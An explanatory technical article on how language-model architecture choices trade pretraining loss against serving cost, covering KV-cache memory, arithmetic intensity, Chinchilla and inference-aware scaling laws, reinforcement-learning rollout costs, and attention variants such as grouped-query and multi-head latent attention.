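# Inference efficiency and pretraining loss as rival aims in language-model architecture design

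## What it costs to train a language model and to serve it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Its architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are, and what arithmetic each one does. The developer chooses the architecture before training starts, and that choice affects the cost of both training and inference. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. The developer pays for training once per model, while the cost of inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. The design that predicts best for a given training budget is often not the cheapest to run, and several parts of current models exist mainly to make serving cheaper.

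### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it works through an enormous body of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets "I really like" and returns a probability for every possible next token, and the scorer looks up the probability of "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, the scorer takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

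loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given all tokens before it)

This is the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models (models fresh from pretraining) on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and one unnamed model about 0.76, according to Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. Undoing the logarithm gives typical probabilities (strictly, geometric means) of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.08 on this text, so an architectural change that adds 0.01 or 0.02 to the loss matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining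 loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 per year since. A penalty of 0.02 was equivalent to most of a year of progress at the old pace and is equivalent to about seven weeks at the new one.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to adopt this as a common measure because he sees progress in training predictors as the key to progress in AI generally. Raschka adds that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, though it still tracks perceived real-world performance surprisingly well. He would also like to see OpenAI's chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of the date, which is the axis needed to compare architectures.

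The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. By convention an addition or a multiplication counts as one, and a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter (each learned number, or weight) takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. Processing a token therefore takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes another 4. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, gives the resulting rule of thumb:

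training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter to train on a token, and 2 to process one when serving, leaves out part of the work of attention. That part exceeds the rest only when the training texts are longer than about eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a large model. By this rule, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 78 billion FLOPs to train on a token and 26 billion to process one when serving. Serving differs from training in more than this threefold gap in computation, because of how the layers use memory.

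### Attention, feed-forward layers and experts

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer updates these vectors in two steps.

The first step is attention, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the new token's query *q* with the key of every earlier token by taking dot products, converts the scores into weights that add up to one (the softmax function), and returns the average of the values under those weights:

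output = softmax(*q* · *K*ᵀ / √*d*) · *V*

Here *K* and *V* hold the keys and values of the tokens so far, and *d* is the length of one key. Loosely, a key is a label, a value is the content behind the label, and the query is the search term. A layer does this many times in parallel with separate, shorter vectors. Each copy is called a head, and a fourth matrix combines the heads' results. Meta's LLaMA 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, has 40 layers with 40 heads each, and every key and value is 128 numbers long.

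The second step, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector with a matrix multiplication, applies a simple non-linear function, and shrinks the vector back to its original size with another matrix multiplication. In a typical design, this layer contains about three quarters of the parameters.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model has 256 such experts per layer, plus one that processes every token. The router picks 8, so 9 are active, and the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token (Raschka, 2025). The FLOPs needed for training and serving scale with the number of active parameters, while the memory a server needs scales with the total.

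### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user sends an 8,000-token document and asks for a 500-token summary. In the first stage, called prefill, the server runs the entire input through the model at once and produces the first token of the summary. In the second stage, called decode, the server feeds each new token back into the model to get the next one. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a plain decoder needs 499 more passes through the whole model to finish the summary.

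Each of those passes has to compare a new query with the keys of all earlier tokens. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* shows that if a server recomputed the keys and values on every pass, the feed-forward work for an answer of *n* tokens would grow with *n*² and the attention work with *n*³. But a token attends only to what precedes it, so its keys and values never change once computed. The server can store them in a KV cache, so that the feed-forward work grows with *n* and the attention work with *n*².

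The price is memory. For one request the cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for keys and values. For LLaMA 2 13B, at the usual two bytes per number, that comes to about 0.8 megabytes per token and 6.7 gigabytes for a request of 8,192 tokens. The weights of the entire model take 26 gigabytes, so four such requests need more room than the model does. Llama 3 70B, a later and larger model, has a leaner cache of 327,680 bytes per token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that it still reaches 42 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens and 328 gigabytes at a million, when an H100, NVIDIA's widely used data-centre chip, holds 80. Architects can shrink the amount per token, and have done so by large factors. With ordinary attention the cache keeps growing in proportion to the length of the text.

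### Operations per byte

A chip has to bring numbers from its memory to its processors before it can do arithmetic on them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can move per second. Whether bandwidth or arithmetic sets the pace depends on a ratio, the arithmetic intensity of the work:

arithmetic intensity = FLOPs performed / bytes moved

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOPs per second in the common two-byte format and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from memory, a ratio of roughly 295 FLOPs per byte. Work that needs fewer FLOPs per byte is memory-bound, meaning that the processors sit partly idle while data arrives, and work that needs more is compute-bound. The ratio has roughly doubled across NVIDIA's generations, from 139 on the V100 to 281 on the B200, according to figures in *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025).

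Batch size is the number of vectors that share a multiplication. For example, an H100 might multiply a 4,096 by 16,384 feed-forward matrix first by one token's vector and then by 256 of them together.

| | Batch size 1 | Batch size 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.134 billion FLOPs | 34.4 billion FLOPs |
| Bytes moved | 134 million | 145 million |
| Arithmetic intensity | 1 | 237 |
| Time to move the bytes | 40 microseconds | 43 microseconds |
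| Time for the arithmetic | 0.14 microseconds | 35 microseconds |

The chip has to load the matrix once whether it multiplies one vector or 256, and the matrix accounts for nearly all the traffic. With one vector, the processors work for about a third of 1% of the time. With 256, the chip does 256 times as much arithmetic in 8% more time. As long as the batch is small next to the matrix, intensity is about equal to batch size. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* derives this approximation in general form.

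This explains the difference between prefill and decode, the two stages of a request. The vectors in a batch can all come from the same text, so in prefill a prompt of a few hundred tokens fills the batch by itself and keeps the processors busy. In decode each request contributes only one token per pass, so the server would need about 300 simultaneous requests to reach the threshold.

A larger batch does not help attention, because users share the model's weights but each has a separate cache. During decode, the server performs one multiplication and one addition for every two-byte number it loads from a cache, so attention's intensity is about 1 whether the server has one user or a thousand. In prefill, the intensity is about half the prompt length, because every token in the prompt reuses the same keys and values. A prompt of 480 tokens therefore reaches the break-even point of 240 on Google's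 TPU v5e chip.

As texts get longer, the caches make up even more of the data read in each pass. Llama 3 70B loads 140 gigabytes of weights per pass. With 32 requests in the batch, Singh's figure for cache size implies that the caches are larger than the weights once each request passes about 13,000 tokens. Beyond that length, most of the time goes to rereading old keys and values. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly treats the cache, more than model size, as the limit on generation speed.

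### Speed for one user and throughput for all

When bandwidth sets the pace, a simple estimate gives the shortest possible time for one decode pass:

time per pass = (batch size × cache per request + weights) / memory bandwidth

How To Scale Your Model gives the example of serving LLaMA 2 13B on eight TPU v5e chips, which have 128 gigabytes of memory in total. Each request has a cache for 8,192 tokens.

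| Requests in the batch | Memory needed (GB) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 201 | 201 |
| 16 | 133 | 49 | 788 |
| 64 | 455 | 14 | 923 |
| 240 | 1,634 | 4 | 964 |

These are theoretical ceilings, and real servers fall short of them. Serving 240 requests at once instead of 1 multiplies total output by less than five and makes each user's answer fifty times slower. This hardware runs out of memory at about 16 requests, so it can't reach the highest total output. Within that limit, an operator can sell fast answers at a high price per token or slower ones at a lower price.

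Users also notice the delay before the first token, which depends mostly on prefill. When one machine does both prefill and decode, a long prompt from one user stalls the answers of other users in the batch. Large operators therefore often run prefill and decode on separate machines and send the cache across the network, which is another reason to keep the cache small.

### Two design problems

An architect could set out to solve either of two problems.

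| | Lowest loss | Cheapest serving |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Training FLOPs | Quality, as loss or as test scores |
| To minimise | Pretraining loss | Cost per served token |
| What counts | Active parameters × training tokens | Bytes read per token, memory for weights and caches, FLOPs |
| What drops out | The KV cache, which pretraining does not need | The cost of the training run |

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, illustrates the lowest-loss problem. Magic reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOPs, for roughly half a million dollars of computing. This result does not establish what the model costs to run, and DeepSeek designed V4 and its successor with serving in mind.

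How To Scale Your Model repeats the LLaMA 2 estimate for a model with the same number of parameters and a cache one fifth the size. With the smaller cache, 64 requests fit into memory instead of 16, total output rises from 788 to 3,757 tokens per second, and each user gets 59 tokens per second instead of 49. By the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, the two models take the same compute to train, so an architect who looked only at loss per training FLOP would have no reason to prefer the one with the smaller cache, and would reject it if its loss were even slightly higher.

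*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025), like similar work, looks for the architecture that is cheapest to serve. It starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula that predicts loss from a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, and adds terms for the shape of the architecture. The paper fits the extended formula to models of 80 to 297 million parameters and uses it to choose a design with 3 billion. That design reached up to 42% higher throughput than the architecture of LLaMA-3.2-3B, a Meta model of the same size, with better accuracy.

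In principle, a lab could add the costs of training and serving together and minimise the total. But it would have to forecast how many tokens the model will process over its lifetime, and *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* dismisses an earlier proposal of this kind as impractical for that reason. The cost of serving a token also varies with the chips, the batch size and how much of the traffic is input. Loss is much easier to work with, because a team can train two small models on the same data and compare their losses within days.

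Serving requirements often come as thresholds. The weights and caches must fit in a machine's memory, and a voice assistant must answer quickly enough to be usable. A lab therefore usually looks for the architecture with the lowest loss among those that stay within its training budget and some ceiling on memory, delay or price per token. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a similar rule at Hugging Face, which trains open models. The team accepts a change if it improves performance, or if it brings a benefit such as faster inference or lower memory use without reducing performance beyond a limit the team has chosen. Serving limits also shape the initial design. Hugging Face built SmolLM3 as a plain dense model with 3 billion parameters because it wanted a model that runs on small devices.

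Under such a ceiling, a more efficient architecture can also help the lab reach a lower loss. A smaller cache may raise loss slightly at a given model size, but it also frees memory and bandwidth that the lab can use to run a larger model at no extra serving cost. Whether the lab ends up with a lower loss depends on how much each saving raises it. The lab has to find this out before the main training run because the number of key-value heads is hard to change afterward, although the lab can still store the weights in fewer bits.

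## Model size and training length when inference is counted

The biggest choice in a model's design is its number of parameters (N), which is tied to the number of tokens it trains on (D). Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, so a training budget of C FLOPs fixes only the product N × D ≈ C/6. The same budget can train a large model on fewer tokens or a small one on more. The small model takes less compute to run, because each served token takes about 2N FLOPs.

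### The split with the lowest loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the split that gives the lowest loss. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. All of them were dense, meaning that every token uses every parameter. A short formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, summarises the results:

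L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents α and β are small, doubling the parameters removes only 21% of the size penalty, and doubling the training tokens removes only 18% of the training penalty.

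To find the best split, imagine adding 1% to N and taking 1% from D. The cost stays the same, the size penalty shrinks by α percent of itself, and the training penalty grows by β percent of itself. At the best split the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Together with C = 6ND, this makes the best N grow as C^0.46 and the best D as C^0.54. Two other methods, which estimate the best size from the training runs without assuming the formula, gave exponents between 0.49 and 0.51. Parameters and training tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate. Practitioners turned this into a rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives N = √(C/120).

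DeepMind trained its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, using about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. The rule gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost exactly that model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on nearly every test, including 67.6% against 60.0% on the exam-style benchmark MMLU. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size and so cheaper to serve. In 2022 labs were building models larger than the size that minimized loss for their training budgets, so training smaller models on more tokens reduced both loss and inference cost.

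Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the loss formula's original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, not the 20 that DeepMind used. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding made the error worse. Their refitted constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366) give about 20.

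*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget.

### Adding the tokens that users will consume

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem round. They fixed the loss and minimised the FLOPs of training and serving together:

minimise 6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf, subject to L(N, D) = target

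D_inf is the number of tokens, input and output, that the model will process over its lifetime. The condition for the best split becomes

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + D_inf/3D)

The new factor is always greater than 1 and grows with demand. Each parameter now adds FLOPs in both training and inference, while each training token adds them only in training. The model that minimizes total FLOPs is therefore smaller, and more training offsets the higher loss from its limited size. Inference uses as many FLOPs as training when D_inf reaches three times D. There is no general closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved for N and D numerically.

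This example uses a target loss of 1.96 and their version of the original constants (α = 0.336, β = 0.283). Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOPs.

| Lifetime inference tokens | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training cost | Inference cost | Total | Total for the 30-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 billion | 1.56 trillion | 52 | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
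| 5 trillion | 16.4 billion | 3.27 trillion | 199 | 3.22 | 1.64 | 4.86 | 5.81 |
| 10 trillion | 13.6 billion | 4.43 trillion | 326 | 3.61 | 2.72 | 6.33 | 8.81 |

At 5 trillion tokens, the smaller model needs 15% more FLOPs to train than the 30-billion model and 45% fewer to serve, which reduces the total by 16%. At 10 trillion tokens, the total falls by 28%. The serving saving outweighs the extra training compute because the 30-billion model minimises training compute. Near that minimum, a modest reduction in size adds little training compute, while serving compute falls in proportion to the parameters removed.

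The refitted constants strengthen the case for training a smaller model on more tokens. With them, the lowest-loss rule pairs 30 billion parameters with about 0.58 trillion training tokens. If the model will process 10 trillion tokens at inference, the design that reaches the same loss with the least total compute has about 11.6 billion parameters and 2.45 trillion training tokens. It uses 43% less compute for training and inference combined.

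FLOPs also understate the cost of decode, because limited memory bandwidth leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. Sardana and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation in dollars, assuming that chips reach 50% of their peak arithmetic in training and prefill but only 1% in decode. For a loss of 1.96 and about 5 trillion inference tokens, the cheapest model shrinks to 8.6 billion parameters with 12.1 trillion training tokens, and the cost falls from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. The 1% figure applies to small batches, so an operator who keeps large batches full would have less reason to choose such a small model.

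That design has about 1,400 training tokens per parameter, whereas almost all the data behind the Chinchilla law came from runs with fewer than 100. To test the formula at such high ratios, the team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They trained only the smallest model at 10,000, and the largest only at 20. Loss kept falling throughout, and average scores on a broad set of tasks improved with it. The results did not support an earlier conjecture that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla size could never catch up.

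The gains came more slowly than the formula predicts. When the team fitted the constants only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, the formula overestimated the benefit of longer training, and no set of constants matched the longest runs of the smallest model. The smaller models in the table would therefore probably need more training tokens than it shows.

Developers had already gone beyond the figures in the table. Meta trained LLaMA 7B on 1 trillion tokens, Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, or about 140, 290 and 1,900 tokens per parameter.

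A smaller model can also make more attempts at a question with the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fix the FLOPs per answer, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. If a large model solves a problem 40% of the time and one half its size solves it 30% of the time, two independent attempts by the smaller model include a correct answer 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. The team fitted laws of this kind to 106 models and again found that the optimum was a much smaller model trained for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The method needs no forecast of lifetime demand, but it assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt. All the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were simple.

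### Why a smaller model can be slower

In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) avoid forecasting lifetime demand by limiting parameters, training tokens and latency (the time a user waits for the answer). They then look for the lowest loss within those limits.

Latency doesn't follow from the parameter count. On one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, with a single request of 128 input and 256 output tokens, the 1-billion-parameter MiniCPM-1B took longer than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-14B. The layers of a model have to run one after another, while the arithmetic inside a layer runs in parallel. Adding layers therefore lengthens every pass in proportion, and widening the layers of a small model adds almost nothing. Bian and colleagues put the shape into the Chinchilla law as one extra factor:

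L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × (1 + ε × R^γ)

R is the model's width divided by its number of layers, and ε and γ are two more fitted constants. The team fitted the law to 63 models with 80 to 339 million parameters. The fitted law predicted the loss of larger models to within 1.2%, while the original law had errors of 2.7% to 4.1%.

They then trained three models of about 1 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens. The 24-layer model took 3.61 seconds to answer, and a wider 12-layer model took 1.96 seconds. Both averaged 0.52 on the test tasks.

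The test favours shallow models, though. The slower model took about 14 milliseconds per token, but an A100 can read the weights of a model that small in two or three milliseconds. Much of the remaining time was presumably the fixed overhead of starting each layer's operations, which matters far less on a busy server with a large batch.

*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* also objects that removing layers tends to hurt generalisation after fine-tuning. It holds the number of layers fixed and varies the width *d* and the ratio *r* of feed-forward to attention parameters:

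L = (a₀ + a₁ log(*d*/√N) + a₂√N/*d*) × (b₀ + b₁ log *r* + b₂/*r*) × L_opt(N, D)

L_opt is the lowest loss that any shape reaches for the given N and D. In each bracket, the logarithm rises and the reciprocal falls as the variable grows, so the loss is U-shaped and lowest at an intermediate value. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the best ratio was about 1, compared with 4.8 in Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B. Serving favours a higher ratio because attention layers with fewer parameters have smaller KV caches.

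Grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one key-value head, had a large effect on speed. The law has no term for it because the loss did not change smoothly with group size. The method instead uses the law to set the width and the ratio, then tries each possible group size.

| 1-billion-parameter design | Feed-forward to attention ratio | Query heads per key-value head | Loss | Average score |
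|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 4.80 | 4 | 2.803 | 54.9 |
| Lowest loss | 1.07 | 4 | 2.782 | 57.0 |
| Fastest at LLaMA's loss | 3.60 | 9 | 2.804 | 55.4 |

The search first found a design with a loss 0.021 below LLaMA's, then gave up that whole margin for speed. At 3 billion parameters, the fast design had a loss of 2.620, nearly the same as the lowest-loss design's 2.619 and slightly below LLaMA's 2.625. The experiments covered more than 200 models, all dense and none larger than 3 billion parameters, and did not go beyond pretraining.

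### Reinforcement learning as inference demand

A lab can't forecast what users will ask for, but it can plan its own inference, much of which now goes into training. After pretraining, developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task such as a maths problem, a checker scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. The model generates each attempt, or rollout, token by token on the same kind of software that serves users. Every update changes the model, so the lab has to keep generating new rollouts.

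The share of each reinforcement-learning step spent generating answers depends on how long the answers are. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. In its own runs, which had shorter answers, generation took 49% of the step, rising to 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 81% of the step for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 87% for an MoE model with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning with checked answers used 1,697 GPU-hours in that project, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation combined.

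Generation takes most of the time in reinforcement learning because memory bandwidth limits rollouts just as it limits serving, as *SortedRL* (2026) notes. By FLOPs alone, generation would be about a quarter of the work, since generating a token takes a third as many FLOPs as training on it.

Design choices that make a model cheap to serve, such as a smaller KV cache, therefore also make post-training faster and cheaper. If generation takes 81% of a training step, an architecture that decodes twice as fast shortens the step by about 40%.

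Speed for a single request also matters, because in the usual synchronous set-up an update waits for the slowest rollout, and a few answers run far longer than the rest. In traces that *BatchGen* (2026) analyses, the last few sequences took up 30% to 80% of the rollout time and left most of the chips idle. Once the batch is nearly empty, the remaining time depends on how fast the model writes a single answer rather than on throughput.

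Rollouts need more accurate token probabilities than ordinary serving does, because the training update uses them. If the serving software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software, the error distorts learning. Gholipour and colleagues list differences in numerical precision among the causes of this mismatch, so lowering precision during rollouts can harm training even when a user would never notice the difference.

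### Tokens per parameter in DeepSeek V4

The two MoE models that DeepSeek (2026) released as V4 show how far practice has moved from the rule of 20. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to both after pretraining.

| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 33 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 13 billion |
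| Tokens per total parameter | 21 | 113 |
| Tokens per active parameter | 673 | 2,462 |

V4-Pro's 21 tokens per total parameter is close to the Chinchilla ratio only by coincidence. Hoffmann and colleagues studied dense models, in which every parameter is active, and their rule balances loss against training compute of 6ND. In an MoE model, that compute depends on the active parameter count. Measured per active parameter, V4-Pro's ratio is 34 times Chinchilla's and V4-Flash's is 123 times. This comparison is also loose, because the inactive parameters lower the loss too, and scaling laws for MoE models account for them separately.

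By the same rule of thumb, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to pretrain. Under the Chinchilla rule, that compute would have gone to training a dense model with about 280 billion parameters on about 5.7 trillion tokens. Such a model would need nearly six times as many FLOPs as V4-Pro to serve each token, although its weights would take up far less memory.

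## Attention with smaller cache entries

A server reads fewer weights per token when the model is smaller, but on long texts the KV cache makes up most of the memory traffic. The cache grows with the number of key-value heads, and the original transformer has one for every query head.

Model designers have shrunk the cache by sharing one set of keys and values among several query heads, or by storing the keys and values in compressed form.

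### Sharing keys and values

Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out how much memory traffic attention causes per arithmetic operation. During decode the ratio is roughly

*n*/*d* + 1/*b*

where *n* is the length of the text, *d* the width of the model and *b* the batch size. A larger batch shrinks only the second term. Shazeer's remedy, multi-query attention, keeps all the query heads and gives them a single key-value head. Each query head still computes its own weights over the text, but they all search the same labels and draw on the same content. This divides the cache by the number of heads:

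2 × layers × numbers per head × bytes per number

Shazeer tested multi-query attention on language models with 192 million parameters and eight heads. The baseline and multi-query models trained for the same number of steps, and Shazeer widened the multi-query model's feed-forward layers so that the parameter counts matched. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 29.9 to 30.2 with multi-query attention, a loss increase of 0.010. Four other models without sharing had equally small caches because they used fewer or narrower heads, and their losses were 0.033 to 0.043 above the baseline.

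In a matched pair of translation models with 211 million parameters, loss rose by 0.015 and decode time per token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

Large models have more heads, so a single shared key-value head replaces more of them. Multi-query models can also be hard to train. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, trained several from scratch, saw frequent loss spikes, and found that the finished models diverged during fine-tuning on long inputs. They proposed grouped-query attention, a compromise that splits the query heads into *G* groups with one key-value head each:

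2 × layers × *G* × numbers per head × bytes per number

With one group this is multi-query attention, and with as many groups as heads it is the original design.

Ainslie and colleagues started from T5-XXL, an already trained Google model with 11 billion parameters. They averaged the key and value heads within each group, then continued pretraining for 5% of the original number of steps. The scores are averages over seven summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks.

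| Model | Average score | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, full multi-head attention | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| T5-XXL, eight groups | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| T5-XXL, multi-query | 46.6 | 0.24 |
| T5-Large, full multi-head attention | 46.0 | 0.37 |

The multi-query version of the large model was both better and faster than the smaller model with full attention. However, the runs were not matched, because the converted models had 5% more pretraining than the original. Ainslie and colleagues also had no grouped-query model of that size trained from scratch. Most of the scores measure word overlap with a reference summary, which they call a flawed metric. T5 also has a separate encoder for the input, unlike most current language models.

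Later experiments found a clearer price. According to *Bifurcated Attention* (2024), validation loss at a given model size is lowest with full multi-head attention, and a multi-query model needs about 10% more parameters to catch up. Grouped-query attention nevertheless became the standard choice, often with eight key-value heads. DeepSeek's first 67-billion-parameter model has 95 layers, eight key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so at two bytes per number each token takes

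2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a much later model, supports this figure. The model caches 890 bytes per token, partly because it shares caches across layers and stores them as four-bit numbers. DeepSeek describes this as a 437-fold reduction from its first model, which implies that the first model cached about 389,000 bytes per token.

### Compressing keys and values

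DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in 2024. The successor, V3, has 61 layers, 128 heads and 128 numbers per head, and represents each token as a vector *h* of 7,168 numbers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each layer first multiplies *h* by a down-projection matrix, which produces a latent vector *c* of only 512 numbers:

*c* = *W*_down · *h*

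Two up-projection matrices then expand the latent into keys and values for all 128 heads:

*k* = *W*_key · *c*  and  *v* = *W*_value · *c*

Each head therefore has its own keys and values, unlike in grouped-query attention, but they are all computed from the same 512 numbers. The server caches *c* and discards the rest.

Position needs separate treatment. Most current models mark a token's place in the text by rotating its queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position, a method named rotary positional embedding (RoPE). In MLA the rotation would fall between the up-projection and the comparison with the query, where it would block a shortcut that decode relies on. DeepSeek therefore leaves the expanded keys unrotated. A further matrix computes a short key of 64 numbers directly from *h*, the layer rotates that one, and all heads share it. Each attention score is the sum of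 two dot products, one for content and one for position. The cache holds the latent and the positional key:

layers × (latent + positional key) × bytes per number = 61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes

There is no factor of 2 for keys and values because one latent serves for both. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure of about 70 kilobytes, compared with 328 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for LLaMA-3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention.

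Those models differ in depth, so the effect of the attention design is easier to see with everything else held at V3's settings.

| Attention design | Numbers cached per layer | Bytes per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multi-head | 32,768 | 3,997,696 | 512 GB |
| Grouped-query, eight groups | 2,048 | 249,856 | 32 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 70,272 | 9 GB |
| Multi-query | 256 | 31,232 | 4 GB |

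The saving would be worth little if the server had to expand every cached latent again for each new token. It can avoid this because matrix multiplication allows regrouping:

*q* · (*W*_key · *c*) = (*W*_keyᵀ · *q*) · *c*

The server converts each head's new query from 128 numbers to 512 and compares it with the old latents directly, which avoids expanding thousands of them. It then averages the latents using the resulting weights and applies *W*_value once, to the average. Converting the query and applying *W*_value take the same amount of computation however long the text is.

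For each cached token, an MLA head compares 576 numbers and averages 512, which takes 1,088 multiplications, while a grouped-query head needs 256. *GLM-5* (2026) lists this extra arithmetic as a disadvantage of MLA. It reports that using a third fewer heads and making each one wider reduces the computation needed for decode, with no loss of quality.

The shortcut is useful only in decode. In prefill there are as many new queries as keys, so converting the queries instead does not reduce the work. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* reports that the shortcut made attention up to 103 times faster in decode and up to 2.2 times slower in prefill. Both forms give the same result apart from rounding, so a server can use the shortcut in decode and the ordinary form in prefill.

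### The effect on loss

DeepSeek supports MLA with ablations (tests that change one component) in its V2 paper. According to Raschka, MLA matched or slightly exceeded full multi-head attention in these tests, while grouped-query attention scored below it.

*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with models of 2.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same 98 billion tokens, and adjusted the feed-forward layers so that every design had the same parameter count. *SAS* (2025), which introduces another attention variant, includes a similar comparison on a collection of books. Converting the perplexities to losses gives the following differences from full multi-head attention. The figures for Liu and colleagues are approximate because they come from an average over seven datasets.

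| Test | Parameters | Multi-query | Grouped-query | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | 192 million | +0.010 | – | – |
| *SAS* | 350 million | +0.009 | +0.017 | +0.016 |
| *SAS* | 2.7 billion | +0.007 | +0.005 | +0.015 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2.9 billion | +0.032 | +0.020 | −0.010 |

The two tests at nearly the same size disagree about MLA, perhaps partly because their training recipes differ. Liu and colleagues noticeably improved MLA's results by correcting a mismatch in scale between its positional key and its other keys. They had reason to tune MLA well, since their own proposal modifies it. Grouped-query attention's deficit against MLA also depends on the rest of the architecture. It fell from 0.030 to 0.012 when they added a learned gate to the attention output.

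The measured loss penalty also depends on the test text. In Liu and colleagues' runs, grouped-query attention matched full attention on held-out text from the same source as the training data. Its loss was higher on text from other sources, and the gap reached 0.06 on the Pile, a mixed collection of texts. A lab that measured loss only on its own training distribution would have concluded that sharing keys did not increase loss.

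Developers have come to regard MLA as a design for large models. Raschka reports hearing from colleagues that grouped-query attention works better, or is at least easier to get right, in models below about 100 billion parameters. The Indian developer Sarvam used grouped-query attention in its 30-billion-parameter model and MLA in its 105-billion-parameter model.

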